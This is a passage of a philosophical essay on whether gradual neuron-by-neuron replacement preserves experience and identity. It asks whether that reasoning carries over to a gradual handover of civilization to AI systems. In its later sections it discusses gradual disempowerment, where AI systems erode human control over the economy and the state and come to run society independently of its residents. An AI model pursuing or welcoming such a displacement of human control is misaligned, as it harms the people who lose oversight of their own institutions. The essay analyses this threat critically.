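Both arguments suppose that a silicon device can match a neuron, which may be impossible. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that evolution has so entangled the brain's signalling with its metabolism that few other materials could do the same job. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by diffusing through cell membranes, so a chip might have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. A neuron's activity also changes how it will respond later, and the chip would have to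 change in the same way. Even a device that could in principle work out the right output might be too slow, because simulating one interaction between proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth cites a newer example, a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels which showed that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip has no such compounds to clear, but it would still have to fire as if it did to match the neuron's output. Seth also draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that replacing living parts with non-living ones would inevitably alter both the brain's inner workings and the person's behaviour. If behaviour changes, it would not be odd for experience to change too.

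Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection. He replies that if silicon cannot duplicate what neurons do, then silicon isomorphs do not exist, and a principle about isomorphs is unaffected. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle, since she asks only whether other materials could have the brain's organization. Seth, however, doubts that we can learn much about our world by imagining things that its laws probably rule out.

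Chalmers's reply saves the principle but makes it less useful. If no silicon system ever met its condition, the principle could still be true, but it would give us no reason to expect experience in any silicon system. His defenders can answer that an isomorph needs to match only the details that affect what the brain does, and that much of the chemistry may not affect this. How much of the chemistry matters is an empirical question, which philosophers cannot settle by stipulating a perfect chip. In a forum post, *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Alfredo Parra (2025) writes that the idea of such neurons was once essential to his concern for digital consciousness, but that it does not withstand closer scrutiny.

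### Whether experience could fade unnoticed

Other critics grant that a chip could perfectly replace a neuron, but deny that fading experience is so implausible. Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the thought experiment begs the question. If experience depends on what a brain is made of, then replacing neurons would change experience, and the person need not notice the change. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, likewise finds nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would miss a real difference if the front of the brain kept receiving exactly the same signals.

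People with Anton syndrome are blind but believe that they can see. Chalmers answers that such cases involve damaged reasoning, while Joe's reasoning works perfectly. According to Mogensen, Block replies that Joe has a malfunction too, because the processes by which he inspects his own experience give false results. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organization is normal would assume that organization is all that matters. This complaint is fair because Chalmers's claim that healthy, rational beings can judge their own experience is a generalization from creatures with ordinary brains, and it might not hold for a half-silicon brain like Joe's.

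Mogensen gives a different answer, which draws on theories of vagueness and does not dispute Chalmers's claim about introspection. He starts from a biological view of consciousness, on which a vivid experience of the game is a certain brain-wide pattern of activity in neural tissue. Halfway along the series, the same pattern runs through a mixture of neurons and chips, and it is unclear whether the mixture counts as a brain. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anybody else. Similarly, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but it is certain that he does not have a dimmer one. So Joe is never both definitely conscious and definitely wrong about his experience.

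Epistemicists cannot take this route because they believe in hidden sharp boundaries, so they must say that installing one particular chip ends a vivid experience. Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. Suppose someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until the marks no longer form a sentence. In the same way, an experience might keep its vivid content until its physical basis could no longer support it.

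Mogensen's answer needs one more assumption, because the surgeons might begin by replacing all the neurons that handle vision. If hearing were conscious independently of sight, Joe would then hear the game, see nothing, and fail to notice, which is just what Chalmers finds incredible. Mogensen therefore assumes that sights and sounds are conscious only as parts of a single overall experience. Joe either has the whole experience or has none of it, or it is indeterminate which. Chalmers accepts a similar view, with some caveats. Giving it up might cause him other trouble, because one of the main reasons for rejecting it is a theory that activity in small regions at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Such experience might never become available for a person to report, so even a healthy person could be wrong about it.

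Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it hard to believe that there could be no fact about whether someone is conscious. Mogensen replies that consciousness presumably evolved by small steps, and that it is just as hard to believe in a sharp line between the last unconscious ancestor and the first conscious one. He shows that people who think Robot lacks experience can avoid concluding that Joe is bizarrely mistaken, if they accept that experience comes as a whole and that consciousness either has borderline cases or ends suddenly. He does not show that Robot actually lacks experience, but Chalmers's argument is much less decisive than its numbered steps make it seem.

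### What the patient's reports are worth

Moravec's patient decides whether to go ahead by pressing the button and checking whether anything feels different. This is a poor test because, if the simulation is accurate, the patient will say nothing has changed whether or not anything has. Chalmers says there is no point in trying his own switch because we already know the person would report a constant red. He nevertheless thinks the result would be hard to dispute as evidence. But if the report would be the same whether or not the colours changed, it cannot show whether they did.

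His argument, however, depends on the general claim that rational, conscious beings can judge their own experience, and doesn't need the reports as evidence. But we have to know how far this claim extends before we can use it. A sceptic about Robot already thinks that a system can sincerely describe vivid colours while experiencing nothing, and may see little reason to trust the same words from a system that is 90% silicon.

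Behaviour is even weaker evidence of consciousness when a machine is not an isomorph. Seth warns that people tend to attribute consciousness to anything that shows abilities they regard as distinctively human, especially language. A language model might learn to talk about its feelings as a person does without sharing the organization of a person's brain. Chalmers's principle does not apply to such a system, which might be conscious for other reasons or not conscious at all.

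### Experience without survival

Even if the objections fail and Robot's experiences are qualitatively identical to the original person's, it does not follow that Robot is the original person. Engineers could build Robot in a factory while the person was still at the basketball game. Under Chalmers's principle, both would have the same kind of experience, but they would be two individuals who could go on to do different things.

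In *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, Brown (2024) asks separately whether a computer could have our kind of consciousness and whether a particular person could continue as that computer. He tentatively answers yes to both. He relies on a functionalist theory of the mind to answer the first question, but the second also requires a theory of personal identity. He chooses one on which people continue as whichever later candidate is most closely linked to them, provided the link is close enough.

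Chalmers's argument does not settle whether the patient survives, as his remark about the size of the backup circuit shows. He limits the circuit to about a tenth of the brain, or perhaps a quarter. If it were half, he says, flipping the switch might create a new person, and it would be no surprise if a new person noticed no change. So he allows that a switch could preserve a system's functional organization and still replace the patient with someone else.

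The argument does not depend on a slow process either. Chalmers's series, like Parfit's range of operations, is a set of systems to compare, and nobody has to turn one into the next. It would work equally well if each system belonged to a different patient, or if all of them existed at once. The dancing argument depends on an instantaneous switch, since the speed of the change is part of what makes it hard to believe that the person would not notice it. Chalmers mentions speed as a possible loophole, but he means how fast a system runs, not how long the replacement takes.

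If Chalmers is right, the patient's silicon brain has the same kind of experience whether the operation takes an afternoon or fifty years. Anyone who thinks the slower operation is safer must be concerned with something other than the quality of experience, such as whether the patient's life continues without a break.

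## Whether the speed of replacement affects identity

Slow change seems less likely to destroy a thing's identity than fast change, whether the thing is a ship under repair or a patient receiving silicon chips. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume offers one explanation in *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, where he traces this impression to the way people think about a changing thing.

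### Why gradual change looks harmless

Hume holds that, strictly speaking, a thing stays the same only if nothing about it changes, so adding even a tiny piece to a lump of matter makes it a different lump. People rarely speak so strictly, because their thoughts pass from the old lump to the new one so easily that they hardly notice a transition. They mistake this experience for the very similar one of looking at a single unchanging object.

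His evidence is that the size of a change matters less than its proportion to the whole. A planet that gained or lost a mountain would still seem the same planet, but a change of a few inches can make a small object seem different. Observers also tend to say that a thing is gone if someone replaces a large part of it all at once, but if the same replacement happens little by little, they feel no break at any moment and conclude that nothing has ended. People also accept rapid change when they expect it. A river's water changes completely in less than a day, yet they call it the same river for centuries.

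If this is right, the appeal of gradualness comes from how observers experience change. Someone who watched every repair to Theseus's ship would feel no break, while someone who came back after fifty years might be startled. The ship cannot have survived for one of them and not for the other, so neither reaction shows whether it survived.

Hume also thinks that gradualness alone cannot preserve the impression of sameness. However slowly a thing changes, people hesitate to call it the same once they notice how much has changed in total. They are more willing to do so if its parts serve a common purpose, as a ship's do, and more willing still if the parts depend on one another as causes and effects, as in an oak that has grown from a small plant. He adds that a republic can remain the same while its members, laws and constitution all change, because its members are bound together by government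 and give rise to others who carry it on. A gradualist who appeals to Hume therefore has to show more than that each change is small.

Few philosophers today would accept a standard of identity so strict that a ship could not survive losing a splinter. Explaining why people believe something also doesn't prove them wrong. But anyone who thinks speed matters needs to find a difference between slow and fast replacement in the thing itself.

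### Speeding up the operation

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a 2010 paper, tests whether speed affects identity by imagining a gradual brain replacement and then making it faster. He starts with surgeons who replace 1% of Dave's brain every month, over 100 months, with silicon circuits that do the same job. Chalmers finds it very plausible that Dave survives, at least to the extent that anyone survives the ordinary exchange of matter in the brain over many years.

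Now suppose the surgeons finish in a few hours, replacing one neuron at a time while Dave stays conscious. Chalmers argues that Dave still survives:

1. Replacing one neuron, or a small group, does not interrupt consciousness from one moment to the next.
2. If consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next, it is continuous throughout the operation.
3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness.
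4. If there is a single stream of consciousness, the original person survives.

Shortening the operation from hours to minutes seems to make no difference in principle. If it takes only seconds, the surgeons may be replacing such large pieces of the brain from moment to moment that the first premise becomes less secure. But if Dave survives an operation lasting minutes, it is hard to see why he would not survive one lasting seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, and it is hard to say why this should differ in principle from replacing it over a few seconds. This suggests that if Dave survives the slow operation, he also survives the instant one.

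Chalmers is inclined to accept this conclusion but is not sure of it. He thinks the best reply is that the intermediate systems, part neuron and part chip, play a vital role in passing identity from the first brain to the last, and instant replacement has none. He compares this to the ship of Theseus, which plausibly remains the same ship even if carpenters replace all its planks within days or minutes, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. He also warns that the question about the ship may be partly about how we use words, while the question of a person's survival seems deeper.

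Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives instant replacement. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that asked about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 31% accepted or leaned towards death.

The reply about intermediate systems does not depend on speed. Parfit imagined two operations. In one, a surgeon removes a hundredth of a brain and inserts a replica of that part before removing the next. In the other, the surgeon removes all hundred parts before inserting any replicas. The operations could take equally long, but new parts are joined to old ones only in the first. Parfit doubted that the order of removals and insertions could be the difference between life and death. If it is, removing all the parts first could kill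 the patient however slowly the surgeon worked.

### From slow replacement to scan-and-copy

Wiley and Koene extend the series to scan-and-copy, in which technicians freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, and use the data to build an artificial brain. They argue that a person survives either both slow replacement and scan-and-copy or neither, because instant replacement is an intermediate case between the two. Many people think instead that slow replacement would preserve the person, while scan-and-copy would kill them and produce somebody else.

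In their version of instant replacement, billions of artificial neurons enter a living brain. Each travels to one biological neuron and monitors it until it can model that neuron's behaviour. Then someone flips a master switch, and all the artificial neurons take over at once.

Wiley and Koene connect slow replacement with instant replacement by imagining procedures at every speed in between. Even a procedure that took 100 days, replacing 1% of the brain each day, would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second. Finishing in 24 hours would mean replacing a million a second. These figures imply a brain of about 86 billion neurons. Wiley and Koene raise the same objection here as they do for distance, both to a cut-off speed at which survival gives way to death and to a gradual blend between the two.

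Wiley and Koene then use distance to connect instant replacement with scan-and-copy. An artificial neuron cannot occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces, so even replacement inside the skull moves each neuron's function by roughly 10 to 100 microns. Over a whole brain, these shifts add up to hundreds to thousands of kilometres. They ask why it should then matter if scan-and-copy moves those functions a few metres across an operating room.

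They conclude that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does, though they think both do. If the reasoning applies to civilizations, a handover completed overnight would continue ours just as well as one that took two centuries. Anyone who thinks an overnight handover would end our civilization would have to say the same about the slow one. So a gradualist needs speed, or at least something that usually goes with it, to affect identity.

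Wiley and Koene think it extravagant to claim that survival depends on speed, as they do with distance, because no test of the finished brain could show how quickly it was made. But a thing's present structure does not determine which earlier thing it is. A forgery made last week could match the original painting atom for atom. The speed of an operation is likewise part of a brain's history, and a record of the operation could show it.

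The Conscious Entities blog post *Mind Uploading* suggests that interruption breaks identity. In slow replacement, new neurons join a process that is already running, while scan-and-copy stops the process, turns it into data and starts it again. But the post also points out that a person frozen in an accident and later revived would seem to be the same person despite the interruption. Interruption also cannot explain why slow replacement would be safer than instant replacement, because instant replacement need not stop the brain either.

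### Causation within a thing

Weber denies that slow and instant replacement must affect identity in the same way. He begins with ordinary objects such as trees and cars, which survive the gradual replacement of their parts. But if something replaced every cell of a tree in an instant, the result would be a new tree. Likewise, if a mechanic threw away every part of your car and assembled the same model from new parts, you would have a new car. If speed could never matter, these judgments could not all be right.

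He accepts that they need explaining, because a sceptic could say that slow and fast replacement are the same process at different speeds, and that people prefer the slow one only because of the pace of human thought. He answers that speed matters only as a sign of how much immanent causation there is, in which a thing's earlier states produce its later ones. Philosophers call causation transeunt when one thing acts on another.

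Weber argues that persisting objects cause their own continued existence. A ball, for example, is red and round this afternoon largely because it was red and round this morning. If one of Michelangelo's statues had crumbled away centuries ago, and someone now collected all its original matter and arranged it exactly as before, the result would be a replica. It would have the same matter in the same shape, but the old statue's states would not have produced the new one's in the right way.

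When a thing's parts are being replaced, Weber measures its level of immanent causation by how much of its next state comes from old parts rather than new ones. A replacement starts out new and becomes old through incorporation, the process by which it becomes a working part of the existing whole. A thing can therefore lose all its original parts while old parts continue to cause most of its next state.

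Fast replacement can reduce the level in two ways. If too many parts change in one step, too few old parts remain to integrate the new ones. In the extreme case of instant replacement, new parts alone produce the next state, so the level is zero. Small steps can also reduce the level if they come so quickly that new parts accumulate before the existing parts can incorporate them.

### A model with 100 parts

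Weber illustrates the effect of speed with an object made of 100 identical parts that contribute equally to its next state. A new part takes three units of time to become old. The table shows the object after ten units at three speeds of replacement.

| Parts replaced per unit | Original parts left | Replacements now old | Replacements still new | Level of immanent causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
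| 1 | 90 | 7 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

At one part per unit, the object has ten replacements after ten units. The seven that arrived by the seventh unit now count as old, as do the 90 remaining original parts, so 97 of the 100 parts are old. At ten parts per unit, no original parts are left after ten units, yet old parts still do 70% of the causal work. (The manuscript misprints the three levels as percentages, such as 0.97%, instead of proportions.)

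The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose that an object has N parts, that k of them are replaced in each unit of time, and that incorporation takes T units. Once replacement has been going on for at least T units, the parts from the last T units are still new, and there are kT of them. The remaining N − kT parts are old. If r is the share replaced per unit, k/N, then the level L is

L = (N − kT)/N = 1 − rT

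For example, if r = 0.05 and T = 3, then L = 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The formula holds while replacement continues, as long as rT is at most 1.

Replacing everything at a steady rate r takes a total time D = 1/r, so the formula becomes L = 1 − T/D. The level L depends only on how long incorporation takes compared with the whole replacement. If the replacement finishes before the first new part has been incorporated, L falls to zero.

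This means that a replacement speed is fast or slow only relative to T, the time an artificial neuron takes to become incorporated. In Wiley and Koene's 24-hour procedure, in which surgeons replace a million neurons a second, L would be about 0.999 if T were one minute but only 0.5 if T were twelve hours. In the 100-day procedure, L would still be 0.995 if T were twelve hours.

### From objects to persons

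To apply this to uploading, Weber adds what he calls the narrow mental view, on which a person survives only if their mental life continues in the same underlying hardware, normally the brain. Slow replacement keeps the same hardware while gradually changing it from neurons to silicon, whereas instant replacement and scan-and-copy destroy it and introduce new hardware. He concludes that a person could survive slow replacement but not the other two procedures.

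On a wider mental view, any causal connection between earlier and later mental states is enough for survival. The artificial neurons in the instant procedure have modelled the originals, which provides such a connection, so someone who holds this view could say that the patient survives. Weber grants that philosophers dispute his assumptions. He claims only that it is reasonable to see a significant difference between the procedures, and says he would choose the gradual one.

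Weber's argument also has a gap. He calls continuity of hardware and its functions the necessary condition for survival, and infers that survival is possible when an operation meets it. But meeting this condition does not guarantee survival, because there may be others. Surgeons could slowly turn Parfit into Greta Garbo, giving every altered cell plenty of time to become incorporated. L would stay high throughout, but on many views the person at the end would not be Parfit. Weber avoids this problem for uploading by assuming that each artificial neuron does exactly what the original did. A gradualist about civilizations cannot simply assume that AI successors would do exactly what their predecessors did.

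### What counts as incorporation

Weber says that artificial neurons become old parts of a brain as they take an active part in its functioning, but he does not say how much activity is enough. Exchanging a few signals with neighbouring neurons might be enough. If this took ten milliseconds, L would be 0.999 even in an operation lasting ten seconds, and speed would hardly matter until replacement was almost instant. Or becoming an old part might require the surrounding neurons to adjust their connections to the new one. If this took weeks, many operations that seem slow would be too fast.

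In the master switch case, each artificial neuron observes a particular biological neuron before anyone flips the switch, so the old brain has already shaped it. Weber would still call the artificial neurons new, because none of them has done any of the brain's work. In a variant of the case, each artificial neuron takes over from its partner for one second in every minute, at staggered times, so that only one in sixty is working at any moment. After a year, surgeons remove all the biological neurons at once. By then the artificial neurons have long been working parts of the brain, so by Weber's criterion they seem to be old parts, and the level should remain high. If so, a person could survive losing every original neuron in an instant.

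A slow process can also fail to preserve identity. Suppose a carpenter takes one plank from a ship each month and puts a new plank in a shed. When the old ship is gone, he assembles the new planks into a ship of the same design. The work takes as long as a gradual repair, but no new plank was ever part of the old ship. There is therefore no immanent causation between the two ships, however long the work takes.

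This reasoning could be circular, because if "incorporated" means "now part of the original object", we must already know that the original object still exists before we can measure L. To avoid this, we need a test of incorporation that doesn't mention identity. Hume's remark about animals and plants suggests asking whether the new part and the old ones depend on each other to function. A transplanted heart would pass this test once it was pumping blood and the body was keeping it alive, but a spare heart in a refrigerator would not, even after years.

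### Whether a threshold would be arbitrary

Weber does not say how high L must be for a thing to survive, and his model gives no reason why 0.85 would be enough and 0.70 too low. Wiley and Koene can therefore repeat their challenge about cut-offs and blends. He replies that we already face this problem with trees and cars, if they can survive gradual but not sudden replacement, and that anyone who thinks persons are different would need a further argument. Wherever the threshold lies, the difference between a level near 1 and a level of zero is not arbitrary.

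The process itself might also produce a threshold. The model keeps the incorporation time fixed, which may be too simple if old parts do the work of integrating new ones. Suppose that incorporation takes three units when every part is old, and proportionally longer when old parts are scarcer, so that T = 3/L. A steady level must then satisfy

L = 1 − 3r/L, or L(1 − L) = 3r

At five parts per unit, the level settles at about 0.82 instead of 0.85. Above about eight parts per unit, L never settles, because L(1 − L) cannot exceed 0.25. It keeps falling until the replacement ends, since new parts slow the incorporation of later ones, which leaves still more parts new.

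This limit follows from the assumption that old parts integrate new ones, not from convention, and a different assumption would move or remove it. It shows how a small increase in speed could have a large effect, though it would not prove that the object ceases to exist just above eight parts per unit. Engineers could look for such a limit in a real system, which partly answers the objection that any boundary between safe and unsafe speeds must reflect human prejudice.

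### Speed or something that goes with it

Weber's case rests on judgments about trees and cars, which Hume attributes to the smooth movement of thought. To choose between the two explanations, we need cases where the observer's experience suggests one answer and the causal history suggests another. Suppose that thieves take a ship one night and leave a perfect duplicate. The owner's thoughts pass easily from yesterday's ship to today's, but on learning of the theft the owner will say that this is a different ship. Someone who returns to a ship after fifty years and recognizes none of its planks may still accept that it is the same ship after reading its repair log. In both cases the judgment follows the causal history, as Weber would expect.

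Hume could reply that learning the history changes how easily the mind passes from one ship to the other. His example of a rebuilt church is harder for Weber to explain. When a brick church falls into ruin and the parish builds another in stone, to a modern design, people may call it the same church. Hume says the two buildings share nothing except their relation to the parishioners. The old building's parts did not produce the new one's, so ordinary talk of "the same" does not always follow immanent causation within an object. Weber could answer that the parish continued but the building is new.

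Even if immanent causation is the better explanation, speed matters only because of its connection with incorporation. The staggered artificial neurons show that a sudden removal might be harmless, and the carpenter's shed shows that a slow replacement might preserve nothing. Weber largely accepts this when he calls speed a surface indicator. On his account, slow replacement has an advantage when new parts need time to become incorporated and do become incorporated in that time.

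A gradualist who relies on this account must therefore argue that AI systems would become working parts of the existing society while enough of its old parts remained to integrate them, not just that the handover would take a century. Such integration makes sense for a civilization only if a civilization has parts in the way a brain or a ship does.

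## Why the brain case may not carry over to a civilization

Neurons are clearly parts of a brain. Some writers treat people as parts of a civilization in the same way, and Ramsahoye does so most directly. He quotes Chalmers's description of replacing neurons and applies it to the whole world. He describes civilization as a network of collective intelligence that is gradually exchanging its human agents for "functionally interchangeable" AI agents. He asks whether it is still the same ship and jokes that it isn't, because it is now travelling at warp speed.

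### The argument in social terms

The table sets out what this transfer assumes at each step.

| Step | Brain | Civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A person has a biological brain and conscious experience | A society has human members and whatever a civilization must keep |
| Exchange | A chip takes the place of one neuron | An AI system takes the place of one person, or fills one office |
| Same function | The chip gives the output the neuron would have given | The AI system does what the person would have done |
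| Organization | Experience depends on how the parts are organized, so it does not fade | What a civilization must keep depends on how society is organized, so it does not fade |
| Belonging | The chips become parts of the person, who survives | The AI systems become parts of the society, which survives |

The exchange step requires choosing a unit to replace, and it is unclear whether the social equivalent of a neuron is a person, an office or a task. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, reports that in 2023 Brazilian legislators passed the first law written entirely by AI. Within a year, the French government had built a model to help its parliament consider amendments. No AI system took anybody's seat in either case. If we count people or offices, nothing has been replaced, and the count could stay at zero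 even if AI systems came to do most of the work.

### Whether AI systems do the same work

Chalmers can stipulate that each chip matches its neuron because he is testing a principle about exact functional copies. A gradualist describes what organizations would actually do, and organizations often adopt AI because it works differently from their staff. Ramsahoye calls the new agents "functionally superior" as well as interchangeable, and lists their faster processing, larger memory and ability to run all day. They cannot be both superior in these ways and interchangeable in Chalmers's sense, since a chip that fired faster than the neuron it replaced would change what the rest of the brain did.

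A replacement can also pass every check on its function and still differ in its internal design. In *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, Ronacher (2026) describes how an AI system rewrote one of his software libraries in another programming language. It worked from the library's test suite, a set of automatic checks on what the code does. The new version did many of the same things but had a different design.

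Nobody has a complete set of tests for whether a replacement does everything a judge or a tax clerk does. The clerk's visible task is to process returns, but she also votes, spends her wages, and might refuse an unlawful order or tell a newspaper about it. An AI system that processed returns perfectly would take over only the visible task. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that replacing human labour and cognition can weaken people's control over the economy, culture and the state, including explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice.

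The word "function" is ambiguous. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) distinguish two traditions in the philosophy of biology. In the first, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier instances of the trait, so the function helps explain why the trait exists. In the second, its function is whatever it now contributes to some capacity of the system. Suppose a ministry replaced juries with an AI system to save money, and the verdicts stayed the same. The AI system would have the jury's function in the second sense, but not in the first if juries have lasted because they let ordinary citizens restrain the state.

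Even a good match for each individual may change the whole. Take a panel of three judges who decide by majority, each of whom is wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the others. The panel is wrong when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

If three judges decide cases by majority vote, and each is wrong 5% of the time independently of the others, the panel is wrong in about 0.7% of cases. If copies of one AI model that is also wrong 5% of the time replace the judges, they all make their mistakes in the same cases, so the panel is wrong in 5% of them, about seven times as often. Each AI judge has the same error rate as the person it replaced, but the court has become much less reliable. This can't happen in Chalmers's operation, because each chip matches its neuron's response to every input, not just its average performance.

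A gradualist can reply that people do not copy their predecessors either. A new judge rules differently from the old one, and our civilization carries on, so a civilization can survive without exact functional copies. But the neuron argument was persuasive because the copies were exact. Once the new parts behave differently, we have to find out how differently, and whether the difference matters.

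### What a civilization must keep

A brain has a point of view that might survive gradual replacement, but people disagree about what a civilization would have to keep to survive it. The answer might be its institutions, its culture, its power to govern itself, or a population of people living good lives. A society of AI systems that preserved our courts and libraries might meet the first two standards and completely fail the other two.

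The lack of a counterpart also damages the step about fading. Chalmers relies on the implausibility of Joe, the half-silicon patient who misjudges his own experience. A half-lost civilization is not implausible in the same way. Societies gradually lose languages, religions and liberties, often while officials insist that all is well. The Roman Senate went on meeting for centuries after the emperors had taken most of its power. Gradualists therefore have no social version of the premise that Chalmers's argument depends on most.

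Defenders of gradual replacement may drop consciousness altogether and argue only from organization. Institutions survive changes of staff and tools. A court whose clerks once used quills now has different clerks who use computers, and it is still the same court, although it works faster and applies different laws. In some ways this argument is better than the one about neurons, because it starts from real societies and does not require the new parts to work exactly like the old ones.

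In the familiar examples, however, people remained to use the new tools. Computers changed how court clerks worked, but AI systems might replace the clerks altogether. The survival of institutions is also weaker evidence of a civilization's survival than it looks. The Catholic Church grew up in the western Roman Empire, outlived it, and kept using Latin long afterwards, but this does not show that Roman civilization survived. A gradualist who points to courts and universities must therefore explain why our institutions could not outlive our civilization in the same way.

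### Whether a nation could have a mind

Perhaps a society does have a point of view. Schwitzgebel (2015) argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that materialists should take this possibility seriously. Materialists, in his sense, think that people are conscious because their matter is organized in the right way. He argues that they should then accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behave much like us but have very different bodies would be too.

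Some of Schwitzgebel's imaginary aliens look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. No single insect knows anything about Shakespeare, but the creature they form appreciates his plays. If such a creature could be conscious, Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to rule out consciousness in a nation just because its parts are separate animals. The United States pursues goals, responds to threats, and monitors itself through agencies such as the Census Bureau.

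It also moves a great deal of information between its parts. Schwitzgebel compares the connections in a brain with the visual links between Americans, assuming that 1/300 of what reaches their eyes counts as information from other people:

- Brain: 10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each = 10¹⁴
- United States: 3 × 10⁸ people × 10⁸ light-sensitive cells × 1/300 = 10¹⁴

If he is right, a gradualist could apply the neuron argument to a nation, treating the nation as the patient and its citizens as the neurons. On this argument, AI systems that replaced the citizens but preserved the nation's organization would also preserve its experience.

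Chalmers suggested an objection to Schwitzgebel in correspondence, without endorsing it. The complex abilities of the United States might come mostly from the abilities of individual people, and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel answers that human minds may also rely on subsystems that do most of the processing and then share their results. Whoever is right about consciousness, the objection matters for replacement because a person can do a great deal alone, while most of what a brain can do depends on how its neurons are connected. Replacing the people in a civilization therefore changes much more than the material of the network.

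Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, offers materialists a principle that would let them avoid the conclusion that the United States is probably conscious. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that the principle seems ad hoc. But he isn't sure whether his own argument gives reason to believe that the United States is conscious, poses a challenge to materialists, or shows that nobody should trust such sweeping theories of mind.

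Two of Schwitzgebel's remarks make the argument less useful to a gradualist. He notes that the United States acts as a unit in a way that humanity as a whole may not, so a civilization might have no mind even if nations do. He also leaves open whether computers belong to the body of the United States or only to its surroundings, but the gradualist needs AI systems to be part of the body.

### The interests of the parts

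Removing a neuron does not harm the neuron, because only the patient can be better or worse off. If the patient survives in good health and with experience intact, we know most of what we wanted to know about the operation. But a person who loses a position in society may also lose an income, standing among neighbours, or a sense of purpose, so we can know that a society survived without knowing what happened to the people in it.

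Schwitzgebel allows that the creatures inside his aliens' heads could be as intelligent as humans. An alien that replaced them all with chips could not justify it merely by pointing out that its own thoughts would continue, because the creatures would have lives of their own. Similarly, it would be little consolation to a nation's citizens that a national mind outlived them all.

Because people have interests, they also react to being replaced. A neuron keeps firing as before when a chip replaces its neighbour, provided the chip sends the same signals. But lawyers who see AI systems taking over their colleagues' work may strike, vote for a ban, or advise their children to study something else. Replacing some people therefore changes how the others behave, which changes how society is organized.

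Society persists through ordinary turnover, even though retirement and death also remove people with interests. So the fact that members have interests does not by itself show that a handover would end our civilization, though it does mean that the civilization's survival would not be enough to make the handover acceptable. Whether the civilization survives and whether the handover is acceptable are separate questions unless a civilization exists partly for the good of its members, as many people believe. In that case, harm to them would be part of losing it.

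### Absorbing AI systems or shrinking beside them

Most discussions of neuron replacement assume that the chips become parts of the patient. The philosopher Eric Olson holds that each of us is a biological organism and argues that nobody could survive having their body replaced with inorganic parts. S. Matthew Liao disputes the second claim in *Twinning, Inorganic Replacement, and the Organism View* (2009).

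Olson points out in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that few atoms stay in a human body for long, and that a material thing can exchange all its parts as long as it doesn't do so all at once. The difficulty with inorganic replacement is whether the new pieces ever become parts of the organism. If they do not, the organism shrinks. Suppose surgeons slowly replace 50 kilograms of a 70-kilogram woman with machinery of the same weight. The scales still show 70 kilograms, but on this view she weighs 20 and is attached to 50 kilograms of equipment. If the surgeons continue, she will eventually cease to exist, however slowly they work and however well the equipment talks. Olson does not rule out inorganic people, so the machine at the end might be a person, but it would not be her.

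Francescotti (2021) describes how tempting it is to believe that we would persist in inorganic form if the replacement were gradual enough and left no physical gap. Liao argues that someone can believe this and still hold that we are organisms. All known organisms are carbon-based, but he sees no reason why every possible organism must be.

If the material does not decide whether a device is part of an organism, maintenance might. In *Animalism and Brains*, Alexander Pruss defines a prosthesis as a mechanical device that does the work of a bodily part but that the body does not maintain or nourish as it does its ordinary parts. He argues that such devices are not parts of the animal, but he treats a device that the body did maintain as a different case. A commenter on Liao's abstract asks which part supports the other. The robot in the *Terminator* films keeps its living flesh alive, and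 the flesh does nothing for the robot, so the commenter suggests that the flesh is only a sleeve around an inorganic organism.

The same uncertainty applies to a society in which AI systems run the hospitals, draft the laws and manage the power grid. Two observers might agree about every service these systems provide, yet one could describe the society as a civilization that has grown new parts, and the other as a human society that has become very small and depends on machinery outside it.

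The choice between them could depend on who maintains whom. Suppose an AI system controls a city's water supply, while city engineers repair the system, local taxes pay for its electricity, and the council can change its settings. The city and the system keep each other going. Now suppose the systems supplying the city generate their own power, build their own replacements, and would keep running unchanged if every resident left. The residents then resemble the flesh on the robot. Olson grants that things often need outside help to continue existing, such as food or medical care, but says this help "can't do all the work". If the AI systems are outside help, a society they kept going entirely would not be continuing itself.

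Mutual support is not enough to make an AI system part of a society, because two countries can depend on each other's exports without either becoming part of the other. It also matters whether the society's existing procedures apply to the system. For example, a court might be able to overrule it, and the people who work with it might adjust to it as it adjusts to them. Incorporation into a brain required something similar.

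The early part of a handover may matter most. If the first AI systems become parts of the society while humans still do most of the maintaining, then the society is maintaining itself when those systems later build and repair others. Humans could eventually stop doing this work without the society shrinking. But if the first systems never become parts, later systems that depend only on them do not either, and the society shrinks towards its last human member. Two handovers could therefore end with similar machines doing similar work, even though the machines belong to our civilization in only one of them.

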